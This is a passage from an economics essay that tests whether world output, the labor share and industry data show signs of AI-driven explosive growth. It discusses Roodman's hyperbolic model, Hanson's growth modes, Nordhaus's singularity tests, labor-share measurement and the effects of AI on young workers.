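He fitted this to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, using only one figure per decade after 1950 so that short-term fluctuations wouldn't distort the result. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the median simulation starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047. Under the model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 10^−69, but that figure is meaningful only if the model is exactly right.

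The model fits well in one respect, since most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulated histories. But a version that starts a million years ago puts B at 0.52 and the median date at 2060, yet gives humanity a 98 percent chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that our history may have been a fluke, which we can observe only because we survived, or that the model may leave out something important, such as the invention of language.

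The choice of measure matters even more. When Roodman fits the model to population alone, the median explosion date moves to 2175. When he fits it to output per person, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. So the evidence for hyperbolic growth mainly concerns the total size of the human economy, which for most of history was nearly the same thing as population.

### The quality of the ancient data

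Nobody measured world output in 10,000 BCE, so Roodman estimated it by multiplying population by income per person. For income, he used the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000, and 1500 onward, and a subsistence level of 400 dollars a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. For the gaps before 1500, he assumed that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the rise in the logarithm of population.

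Roodman's ancient output figures are largely population figures in another form, so his result is less independent of Kremer's than it looks. The published population estimates aren't very independent of one another either. They rarely differ by more than 30 percent where they overlap, but Roodman attributes this to authors copying or adjusting earlier numbers, so twenty authors who agree may be relying on only two or three investigations.

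To see how much the errors could matter, he took a published uncertainty scale that runs from plus or minus 1 percent in 2000 to plus or minus 100 percent in 10,000 BCE. He lowered every figure in line with its uncertainty, dividing the oldest by about 2.7, and fitted the model again. B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Raising every figure in the same way gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043. As another check, he replaced his series with one by the economist Brad De Long, with both series ending in 2000. B fell from 0.60 to 0.52, and the median date moved from 2031 to 2022.

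These results ease the worry that the ancient figures are all too high or all too low, but they do less to address errors in the shape of the series. If ancient growth came in bursts separated by long stagnation, the interpolation would have smoothed much of that pattern away, and shifting all the figures in one direction wouldn't restore it. This matters because the main rival to the hyperbola is a claim about the shape of the series.

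### A few exponential phases instead

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, offers a rival to the hyperbolic account. It describes history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry once that mode has fully taken over. The average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004.

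The comparison favors Hanson's model over a simple hyperbola because a model with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits the data more closely. The hyperbola has three parameters, while Hanson's model has eight: a starting level and a growth rate for each of its three modes, and two that set how sharply one mode gives way to the next.

Hanson's earliest data also probably contain a mistake. He used a published estimate of half a million people for the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. Roodman found that multiplying the population density by the inhabited area in the original source gives 9.65 million. When he wrote to the source's author, the author readily assumed that the paper contained an error. The mistake would affect the hunting mode but not the later ones. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras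 "pretty poor".

Roodman decisively rejects a single exponential for the whole of history, but nobody in this dispute believes in one, so his statistics don't settle the matter. His better point is that an endless series of ever faster growth modes would also reach infinity in finite time. In Hanson's preferred fit, output doubled roughly eight times during each past mode, and the growth rate then doubled seven to eight times at the transition to the next. Averaged over thousands of years, a hyperbola with B around 0.9 would raise the growth rate by about as much for the same rise in output.

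The hyperbola and Hanson's model are easy to distinguish over a human lifetime. Under the hyperbola, the growth rate rises slowly and continuously, while under Hanson's model it stays roughly constant within a mode and then jumps. If the next jump resembled the earlier ones, his preferred version implies that output would eventually double every two weeks or so. The post's checkable version of this prediction is that, within a century or so, the economy would shift in less than five years to doubling every month or faster.

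The intelligence-explosion account also allows a long period of steady growth followed by a sudden acceleration, but Hanson explains the pattern differently. He considers that a new growth mode may be unable to begin until the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. In both cases size helps bring on the acceleration, as in the hyperbolic-growth account, but the acceleration happens in steps.

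The world economy has grown more slowly than either version of Hanson's model predicted. In his preferred version of 2000, the industrial mode draws level with the farming mode in 2020, when total growth is the average of the two rates, about 5.7 percent a year. A simpler version ends in a mode that doubles every 15 years, or about 4.7 percent growth. Growth may still come in distinct modes, since Hanson may have misjudged only the speed of the present one, but his precise figure of a two-week doubling time for the next mode deserves little confidence. In the abstract of his December 2000 revision, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

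### The acceleration that stopped

The simple hyperbola fits the data less well. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, finds that population and world output both followed hyperbolic curves until the 1970s but have not since. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, though sympathetic to the idea that growth could rise radically, says that the last half-century "lagged very significantly" behind the long-term trend.

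Roodman tested his own model by fitting it, for each date, only to earlier data and checking where the actual figure fell in the range of predictions. If the model were right, high and low results would come in random order. Instead, growth was higher than expected during the first century of the industrial revolution and has been persistently lower since 1960.

A second sign of trouble is that his estimated date for infinite output moved later when he included more recent data. The median date was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019. Infinite output was therefore 31 years away at the end of the shorter dataset and still 28 years away at the end of the longer one.

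By the formula for the time until infinity, growth should be about 6.5 percent a year if B is 0.55 and 28 years remain, ignoring random shocks. By Roodman's figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of 3.7 percent a year. The model's growth rate is therefore about three-quarters higher than the observed one.

Among the replies from defenders of the hyperbola is Roodman's, in the essay version of his work, published by the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He points out that history contains other slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. But a sixty-year slowdown matters more late in a hyperbola than early, even if sixty years is a small part of the twelve thousand that the model covers. Output doubles faster as the curve steepens, so a pause that would hardly matter in the Middle Ages takes up most of the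 time that remained in 1960 before the model predicts infinite output.

A more theoretical reply is that steady growth is what needs explaining. Roodman shows that standard growth models produce it only when economists assume that some outside input, usually population or technology, grows steadily. Once every input depends on output, growth almost always speeds up or collapses. Population is the usual candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at a remarkably steady rate. This is a fair criticism of the standard theory, but it doesn't make the hyperbola's predictions any better.

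The strongest reply drops the simple hyperbola and holds that growth should have slowed, because the demographic transition had already broken the feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. With this change, the hyperbolic-growth account no longer predicts acceleration at any particular date. It predicts that growth will accelerate if machines take the place of the additional people the loop would have produced, and data from the past sixty years can neither confirm nor refute that prediction.

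Roodman cautiously concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Growth could speed up, or output could fall. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy accelerates as before, then output falls to zero as the resources run down.

### How long a test would take

The latest figures show no acceleration. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5 percent for 2025 and forecast 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Its forecast for the United States, where much of the AI industry is, was 2.3 percent for both years.

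The IMF credits strong investment in AI infrastructure with offsetting much of the damage from the war in the Middle East. But this is spending on equipment, which could rise under any of the three accounts or in an ordinary boom. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the fund's view that growth is moving toward countries that sell AI hardware and away from those the energy shock hit hardest, and that the world economy is neither simply slowing nor accelerating.

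These figures would look little different if the world had just rejoined a hyperbola. With B at 0.5, growth would rise only from 3.0 to about 3.5 percent in ten years. The IMF estimates that closing the Strait of Hormuz cut growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points, even after producers and consumers had adjusted, which is enough to offset about six years of hyperbolic acceleration.

Revisions are about as large. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected world growth of 3.2 percent for 2025. The estimate for that year was 3.4 percent by April 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026), and 3.5 percent by October.

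How long a test must run depends on how much growth varies from year to year, which is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average. Over a long period, a realistic standard deviation is between 1 and 2 percentage points. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, for example, and rose by about 6 percent in 2021. The standard deviation for 2024 to 2027 is only about 0.2 points, which is misleadingly small because two of the four figures are forecasts and none of the years contains a world recession.

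The simplest test is to draw a straight line through the yearly growth rates and check whether its slope is more than twice its standard error. With n years of data and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is roughly σ × √(12/n³). On the hyperbolic path, the slope starts at 0.045 points a year and gradually steepens. Combining the two gives these waiting times for a test that begins at 3 percent growth:

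| Standard deviation of yearly growth | Years for an even chance of detecting the rise | Years for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 9 | 11 |
| 1 point | 22 | 26 |
| 2 points | 31 | 36 |

A test started now would probably take until around 2050 or later. By then growth would be between 4.5 and 6.5 percent, and people might well have noticed the faster growth without any statistics. The true waiting times could differ because the calculation treats each year as independent, whereas rebounds follow slumps and booms can last a decade.

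Even a clear rise in the growth rate would not prove that growth is hyperbolic. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which growth can keep getting faster without output ever reaching infinity. Over thirty years, such a curve could look almost identical to a hyperbolic one.

The record since 1960 is long enough for the simple hyperbola's failure to count against it. The record covers more than sixty years, nearly twice the longest wait in the table, and growth should have risen faster in that period because it started from a higher rate. World output grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1960s. With B at 0.5, output would have become infinite after 40 years. The amended account hasn't been tested for long enough, because its waiting time starts only when machines begin to replace people as a source of ideas.

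A sudden break would be much easier to detect. If world growth jumped from 3 to 10 percent, the change would be 3.5 standard deviations even with the standard deviation at its high value of 2 points, and a second such year would rule out most rebounds. The cause would still be unclear, since an intelligence explosion, one of Hanson's new modes, or a one-time switch to an economy that can build its own workers could all produce the jump. Growth in later years would be more informative. It would stay near 10 percent under Y = AK unless people changed how much they invested, but would reach 20 percent within ten years on a hyperbola with B at 0.5.

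## How income is divided between labor and capital

Telling the accounts apart by world output may take decades, but the capital-feedback account also has implications for how income is divided. If capital can produce with less and less human labor, the labor share (the fraction of income that workers receive as wages and benefits) should fall, and the capital share (the rest) should rise. Economists already publish figures for both. But capital can accumulate for a long time without its share of income rising, and its share can also rise for reasons unrelated to runaway growth.

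### The elasticity of substitution

Whether capital's share of income rises as capital becomes more abundant depends on how easily capital can replace labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of using machines. If firms respond by using 1.25 percent more machines per worker, σ is 1.25, and if they use only 0.8 percent more, it is 0.8.

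When capital becomes more plentiful, there is more of it to earn income, but each unit earns less. If capital per worker grows by 10 percent and σ is 1.25, the price of capital relative to wages falls by roughly 8 percent, so capital's total income rises by about 2 percent relative to labor's. If σ is 0.8, the relative price falls by roughly 12.5 percent, so capital's total income falls relative to labor's. If σ is exactly one, the two effects cancel, as in Solow's growth model, where capital's share is always α.

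For large changes we need the exact formula. Economists usually start from a production function in which σ is constant, the same form as the earlier formula for research labor and compute:

Y = (a × K^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

One more unit of capital adds a × (Y/K)^(1−ρ) to output. If firms compete, they pay that amount for it. Multiplying by K and dividing by Y gives capital's share of income, a × (K/Y)^ρ. The same steps give (1−a) × (L/Y)^ρ for labor. Dividing one by the other removes Y:

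capital share / labor share = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

If machines also improve, K becomes B × K, where B is the machines' quality, so a machine twice as good counts as two machines.

If capital earns 40 percent of income, the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. With σ at 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so a tenfold increase in capital per worker multiplies that ratio by 10^0.2, or 1.58. The ratio rises to 1.06 and capital's share to 51 percent.

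| σ | Capital's share after the tenfold increase | Output per worker (before = 1) | Wage (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 27 percent | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 40 percent | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 51 percent | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Wages more than double in every row, including the one where labor's share falls. So a falling labor share doesn't mean workers are getting poorer, at least in this model.

Capital's share also rises slowly when σ is only a little above one. For the share to go from 40 to 80 percent, the ratio of capital income to labor income has to rise sixfold. That takes 7,776 times as much effective capital per worker if σ is 1.25, but only 36 times as much if σ is 2. An economy could therefore be moving toward full automation for most of a century while its capital share rose by a fraction of a percentage point each year.

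### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model around this mechanism and proposed ways to check whether the real economy resembles it. His model has two inputs, labor and "information capital", meaning computers, software and the like. People save a constant fraction of output and invest it. The growth of output is then

growth of Y = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1−α) × growth of L

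where A is the quality of the capital and α is capital's share, which can now change. If σ is below one, α shrinks toward zero, and better computers eventually stop mattering because labor holds everything back. If σ is above one, α climbs toward one, labor drops out, and output becomes proportional to A × K. Growth is then

growth of Y = h + s × Y/K − δ

where h is the yearly improvement in capital, s the share of output that people invest, and δ the share of capital that wears out. This is the Y = AK economy again, except that A keeps rising. Output per machine rises at rate h, so each year's saving buys a proportionally larger addition to the capital stock, and the growth rate itself rises without limit.

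Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and σ of 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing at 200 percent a year even though labor's share of income is approaching zero, because output grows faster than labor's share falls. The growth rate passes 20 percent, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share passes 80 percent.

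The improvement of 10 percent a year comes from outside the model. If it stopped, growth would settle at a constant rate, so the economy fails the stricter test for self-sustaining acceleration. Its output also never becomes infinite at a finite date. The model fits mostly with the capital-feedback account, with some unexplained technical progress added. The model in *Data-Driven Automation* removes both limits, because the economy's own activity generates the data that make capital more productive. Data have diminishing returns, but they don't wear out as machines do.

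### The six tests, and how they look now

Nordhaus changed his tests between versions of his paper. The 2015 version included tests for faster wage growth and for a faster fall in the price of capital goods, and both came out negative. The January 2017 revision had six tests, with a verdict for each. The version published in 2021 has the same six, as listed in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which now updates three of them every month.

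| Test | Sign if a singularity is approaching | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Elasticity of substitution | above one | ambiguous | no rating (hard to estimate) |
| 2. Productivity growth | rising | negative | neutral |
| 3. Capital's share of income | rising | positive, about a century to go | strong evidence |
| 4. Capital relative to output | rising ever faster | negative | no rating (direction unclear) |
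| 5. Information capital's share of all capital | rising | positive, more than a century to go | mild on two measures, strong on one |
| 6. Hidden productivity growth | faster growth outside information technology | negative | no rating yet (no regular data) |

The first test matters most because the whole mechanism depends on it, but it is also the hardest to settle with the available data. Nordhaus used data for US business outside farming from 1948 to 2014. Assuming that technical progress had favored neither input, he estimated an elasticity of 1.08 for the full period and 1.19 for the years since 1965. Allowing for progress that steadily favors one input lowered the full-period estimate to 0.66. The data include shares and quantities but not B, the quality of capital in the share formula. A rising capital share can therefore mean that machines easily replace workers, or that technology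 has changed the balance between them in some other way.

Other economists also disagree about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Nordhaus lists estimates from 0.7, for US manufacturing, to 1.25, which Karabarbounis and Neiman found in 2014. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a newsletter on the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates as capital accumulates, says that most estimates are well below one. If so, when capital accumulated in the past, its returns fell fast enough to keep capital's share of income from exploding.

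For information capital alone, Nordhaus found values above one over most of the period since 1929. But for computers between 2000 and 2015 he got 0.6, because their price kept falling while their share of the capital stock shrank. For software he got 1.25.

Productivity is a simpler test. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that more labor and capital don't explain. In the United States it peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. The Stanford group finds no break from recent levels in this measure or in output per hour worked.

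Capital's share of income has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000. Nordhaus extended the faster trend and found that the share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. The exercise is primitive, as he says, but his simulation supports the idea that the share would move slowly for decades first.

Stanford's rating of "strong evidence" on this test is evidence that capital's share is higher than in 2010, but not that AI has made it rise faster. The researchers fit a straight trend, with persistent random deviations, to data from about 1997 to 2019. They then simulate the years since as if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A measure counts as strong evidence if its latest yearly average is at or above the 95th percentile of these simulations, and as mild evidence from the 80th. Capital's share can therefore earn the top rating by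 continuing to rise as it did before, which is what the group's own note describes.

Six of the group's twelve indicators now rate mild or strong. If nothing had changed since 2010, about one in five, or two to three of the twelve, would do so by chance, though related indicators tend to rise together. Stanford concludes there is no decisive evidence of an economic transformation yet, which seems right.

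In the fourth test, Nordhaus expected capital, adjusted for quality, to grow ever faster than output. In the 2015 version, the ratio of capital to output had fallen 0.5 percent a year between 1960 and 1990, and 0.2 percent a year after 2000. The Stanford group dropped the test because the ratio could move either way. The ratio might rise if firms install a great deal of equipment before that equipment raises output much, but once capital does nearly everything, each unit should produce more and the ratio should fall.

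Real interest rates present a similar problem. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab added them as an indicator and now classes them as mild evidence, up from neutral in its earlier edition. It expects them to rise as capital becomes more productive, whereas Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that they would fall to zero. His own equations support Stanford's prediction, since output per unit of capital keeps growing in them.

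Information capital has become a larger part of the capital stock, mostly through software and research. Software rose from nothing in 1960 to 0.7 percent of private fixed assets in 1990 and 1.6 percent in 2012. Over the same period, information-processing equipment rose from 1.8 to 4.5 percent, then fell to 3.7 percent. By Stanford's count, it has since returned to its early-2000s share of business equipment. The boom in AI data centers would produce this recovery under any of the accounts.

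The last test addresses a common complaint in Silicon Valley that statisticians miss much of what computers do. If statisticians underestimated how much computers had improved, industries that use computers would seem to get more output from the same inputs, so their measured productivity growth should speed up. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration. The computer and electronics industry stood out, with productivity growing 8 percent a year.

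That check can't detect gains that go straight to consumers, so Nordhaus estimated those separately. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5 percent of the economy. If statisticians had underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would have understated total growth by 0.25 points, a quarter of measured productivity growth since 2000. The 2017 revision instead gives 0.025 points, which would hardly matter. The correct figure makes the negative verdict weaker than it looks, but the verdict probably still holds, because Nordhaus regards 10 points as an upper bound and a constant error would hide a higher level of growth without hiding an acceleration.

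He also asked whether growth might accelerate more mildly if consumers spent more and more on the goods whose production improves fastest. Using 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, he found that spending had instead shifted slightly toward goods that had become relatively expensive, which slowed the growth of total consumption by around 0.1 percent a year.

### Would the tests catch a sudden break?

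In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post about the first version, Robin Hanson notes that the data reject four of six predictions and that the best estimates put σ below one, which would rule out the mechanism from the start. He still praises the attempt as a standard for later ones, and asks whether anyone has a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fits better. His question is a fair challenge to people who talk about runaway growth without writing down what they expect to see.

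A reader in a forum thread on *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* objects that Nordhaus is looking for signs of an intelligence explosion in the wrong data. The reader expects the explosion to begin only when AI passes some threshold, so national accounts from before then would show no trace of it.

The objection is correct that all six tests are tests for slow accumulation, so an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies wouldn't affect the results until its products spread. But anyone who discounts negative results as evidence against a sudden break for this reason also has to discount a rising capital share as evidence for one.

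Another reason to distrust long extrapolations is that the share formula assumes σ stays the same. Economists estimated σ from a century of data on machines such as looms, trucks and office computers, which helped workers or took over parts of their jobs. In Nordhaus's example, going from two airline pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none removes labor from the calculation. If AI could do whole jobs, σ might jump well above anything in the historical record, and shares would then change faster. If capital improved by 10 percent a year, with no growth in the number of machines, its share would take about 38 years to double from 40 to 80 percent with σ at 2, compared with 94 years with σ at 1.25.

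Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) notes that even models designed for the steady growth of recent times typically predict explosive growth once capital substitutes very well for labor. The dispute is about whether AI will substitute for labor that well, which can't be settled with past data.

### What counts as labor's share

Nordhaus used the simplest measure, which counts all income other than employees' pay as capital income. This includes a lot of income that has little to do with machines, and he considers his figures an upper bound on the true rise in capital's share.

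The first difficulty in measuring the labor share is how to count self-employed people's income. A baker who owns her shop and earns 60,000 dollars a year is partly paying herself for work and partly earning a return on her ovens. The two parts aren't recorded separately, so statisticians have to estimate the split, often from what employees earn for similar work. In 2013, Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin attributed about a third of the published decline in the US labor share to changes in this estimate over time.

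Higher depreciation can also lower labor's share of gross income without any gain for the owners of capital. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays 60 in wages and needs 15 to replace worn-out equipment. Labor gets 60 percent of gross income but 71 percent of net income, the 85 that people can spend or save. If firms then switch to computers, which become obsolete faster, replacement costs might rise to 18 and wages fall to 58. The gross labor share drops by two percentage points, but labor still gets 71 percent of the remaining 82. A boom in AI chips that last only a few years could easily produce this kind of fall.

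Housing can also raise capital's share of income without any automation. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves and count that rent as capital income, so capital's share goes up when rents rise. Nordhaus prefers the figures for nonfarm business partly because they leave out most of this rent.

Labor's share of US income drifted up from 1929 until about 1980 and has drifted down since. In late 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 54 percent for business outside farming, the lowest level since the series began in 1947. If capital's 46 percent share rose by another 0.47 percentage points every year, as in Nordhaus's projection, it would reach 80 percent shortly before 2100, close to the date he projected with ten fewer years of data.

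Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labor's share of income fell by about 5 percentage points across many countries between 1975 and 2012. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that the world's labor share was 1.6 points lower than in 2004.

### Rival explanations of the fall

The explanation closest to the capital-feedback account is that capital goods became cheaper, so firms bought more of them and hired fewer people. Karabarbounis and Neiman argue for this in the same work that estimates σ at 1.25. The argument works only if σ is above one, because below one, cheaper capital would raise labor's share. The timing also fits poorly. In Nordhaus's 2015 figures for the United States, the price of capital goods relative to wages fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, and by only 0.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2012. Capital's share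 rose fastest in that last period, when the relative price of capital goods was falling most slowly.

Another explanation is that a few dominant firms, which tend to pay out less of their revenue in wages, have taken over more of each market. Suppose ordinary firms pay 70 percent of their income to workers and dominant firms pay 40 percent. If the dominant firms grow from a fifth of the economy to two-fifths, labor's share falls from 64 to 58 percent, even though no firm has changed how it produces anything. David Autor and his coauthors argued in 2020 that much of the American decline happened in roughly this way. If these firms also charge prices well above their costs, the share formula no longer applies, because it assumes competition, and part of what we call capital's share is profit from market power.

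Rising rents could also explain much of the increase in capital's share of income. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that, after subtracting depreciation, the long-run increase in rich countries comes from housing. Reinvestment in machines would not explain an increase in housing income.

Globalization is the remaining candidate. When American companies move the most labor-intensive stages of production to other countries, the work left at home uses more capital relative to labor. Elsby and his coauthors considered this the leading explanation for the United States. It less easily explains a decline in many countries at once, although production that is labor-intensive by American standards can be capital-intensive by the standards of the country that receives it, so labor's share could fall in both.

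These causes can all operate together, and economists haven't agreed on how much each contributes. Labor's share began to fall about 40 years before AI could write a usable paragraph. Attributing the latest part of the fall to AI therefore requires evidence that the trend changed, and so far it has mostly continued.

### AI, wages and young workers

Data on individual jobs are better than national totals for detecting early effects of AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records covering millions of American workers to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. They controlled for other changes at each employer, so that a bad year for one firm wouldn't look like an effect of AI. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed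 work between late 2022 and mid-2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay changed much less than employment.

Humlum and Vestergaard reached a different result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

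Both findings could be true, because employers might stop hiring beginners while leaving the pay of current staff alone, and a study of people in work would miss most of that change. The effects may also differ between the two countries. Neither study is a randomized experiment, and the American one can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in the same occupations, such as the end of the hiring boom in technology.

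Even the larger effect would barely change the labor share. If the affected young people earn 1 percent of all wages, a 13 percent loss in their earnings would be 0.13 percent of wages, or about 0.07 percent of total income. Capital's share has been rising by several times that much each year for other reasons.

Economists mostly have to assume a future value for capital's share of income. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model. In one scenario, AI matters about as much as earlier information technology, and capital's share starts at 30 percent and can never exceed 34 percent. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and capital accumulation alone adds 5 percentage points to the share by 2100. According to the paper, direct evidence on how AI shifts the capital share remains scarce. In both scenarios, the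 share is far below the 80 percent at which growth takes off in Nordhaus's simulation.

The aggregate share also hides differences between workers. Nordhaus considers a case in which AI perfectly replaces unskilled labor while skilled people remain hard to replace. Unskilled wages then fall along with the price of computers, and skilled wages soar. He compares the unskilled workers to nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", who earned a premium for adding columns of figures in their heads until adding machines made the skill worthless. He also allows for the reverse, in which AI does skilled work such as diagnosing patients and teaching classes, while people do simple tasks such as plugging in the machines. The American payroll data look a little more like the reverse case because programmers are skilled by any ordinary standard, although the programmers losing ground are the inexperienced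 ones.

### How far a falling share separates the accounts

If the capital-feedback account is right, the labor share should fall for a long time and in most industries, because capital becomes less dependent on labor by replacing it. Land doesn't specify how fast the share should fall, so either a slow or a fast decline would fit his account.

The hyperbolic-growth account implies no definite path for labor's share of income. Its older, population-driven form required no change in the division of income between labor and capital. If machines become the source of ideas, labor's share would probably fall, but it could stay high if people still did most of the ordinary work.

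An intelligence explosion should change labor's share of income very little at first. Suppose the world has 100,000 AI researchers who each earn $500,000 a year. Their pay totals $50 billion, while world output is more than $110 trillion, so automating all their jobs would lower the world's labor share by less than 0.05 percentage points. The share would change noticeably only once AI spread into ordinary work, by an amount that would depend on which tasks still needed people.

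The accounts differ mainly on breadth and timing, and a further fall in the overall labor share would be weak evidence for any of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the US labor share has an 80 percent chance of dropping another two points over the next five years if the capital-feedback account is true, and a 60 percent chance if none of the three is, since the share has been falling anyway. Starting from even odds between these two possibilities, seeing the drop would raise the probability of capital feedback only to 57 percent. A sustained rise in the labor share would be more informative, because it would be strong evidence against the capital-feedback account.

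Stanford's network-adjusted private capital share is a better measure for this purpose. It is the share of spending on a product that goes to capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose a server costs 100 dollars, of which the maker pays 30 to its workers, keeps 20 as a return on capital and spends 50 on parts. If the parts suppliers pay 20 to workers and 30 to capital, and have no suppliers of their own, capital receives 50 dollars in total and the server's share is 50 percent. At 100 percent, machines would in effect be making machines, and no one along the chain would earn a wage.

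The first place to look for capital feedback is capital's share of income in electronics, because that industry makes the equipment the feedback loop runs on. Housing rents and job losses among young programmers hardly affect this share. As of July 2026, the Stanford group finds it flat or falling slightly, and the highest capital share in any industry remains below its peak from earlier in the century. Market power could distort this measure too, since high profits at a chip company would count as capital income. But profits from the AI boom should have pushed the share up, which makes the flat result more informative.

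The order of events may also help tell the accounts apart. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital's share climbs for decades before growth explodes. In an intelligence explosion, AI research would speed up first and the labor share would fall afterwards, perhaps within a few years. The American labor share began to fall around 1980, long before anyone claimed that AI was speeding up its own development. That order is consistent with capital feedback, but rising rents and the offshoring of factories would explain it equally well.

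## Where acceleration appears first and whether it spreads

National figures such as the labor share combine thousands of industries, so a change in one industry can go unnoticed for years. Industry-level figures could reveal it sooner, but which industries to check depends on which of the three accounts is being tested.

Under the capital-feedback account, investors put money wherever it earns the most. Suppose a new data center earns 20 percent a year and a new bottling plant earns 8 percent. Investors will build data centers until another one would also earn only 8 percent, and then they will build both. Investment may start in any one industry, but it should spread to many.

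Under the hyperbolic-growth account, ideas come from every part of a large economy, and anyone can use them. Faster growth should therefore appear as a broad rise in productivity (output per hour worked). Some industries would still lead, but a rise in only one or two of them would need another explanation.

The intelligence-explosion account implies the most definite order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts AI research first, then technology in general, then physical industry. This order fits the shorter generation time of software compared with anything that needs new factories. Mathematics and computer science should also speed up more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Rules cause delays too. The US drug regulator met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly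 because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a notice period that faster research wouldn't shorten.

Capital feedback and an intelligence explosion are easier to tell apart by whether gains later spread beyond AI research and software than by an initial rush into data centers, which barely distinguishes them.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. In their account, AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy because it depends only on the narrow capabilities. An AI that keeps finding better ways to train AI can speed up its own improvement even if it could never run a warehouse.

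The condition uses some of the letters from the earlier formula for adding loops together. With chips, data and human researchers held fixed, algorithmic efficiency accelerates when

h + ab > 1

where a and b now refer to narrow capabilities only. Broad capabilities accelerate when

h + ab + p > 1

The new term, p, describes changes in the pass-through. The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. If it stays constant, p is zero and both kinds of capability accelerate together. If it shrinks as algorithms improve, p is negative.

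Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 0.5, a is 1 and b is 0.6, for a total of 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate of efficiency by about 7 percent. If p is −0.2, the same doubling cuts the pass-through by about 13 percent, so the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7 percent even though the algorithms are improving faster and faster.

A shortage of data might shrink the pass-through. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems. Larger training runs may be enough to make them better than people at improving algorithms too, but may not be enough for practical work that leaves few records to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term.

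They also call their clean division a strong simplification. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after its release, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

### The weak-link argument

Broad capabilities may still add little to output while people have to do part of each job. Michael Kremer published an early version of this weak-link argument in 1993, the same year as his population study. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since developed it further.

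The argument works like the earlier example of training in two steps. If a programmer spends five hours writing a program and five hours testing it, AI that does the writing instantly doubles output per hour but can't raise it further. In general, if AI fully automates a share s of the time and leaves the rest unchanged, output per hour rises by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − s)

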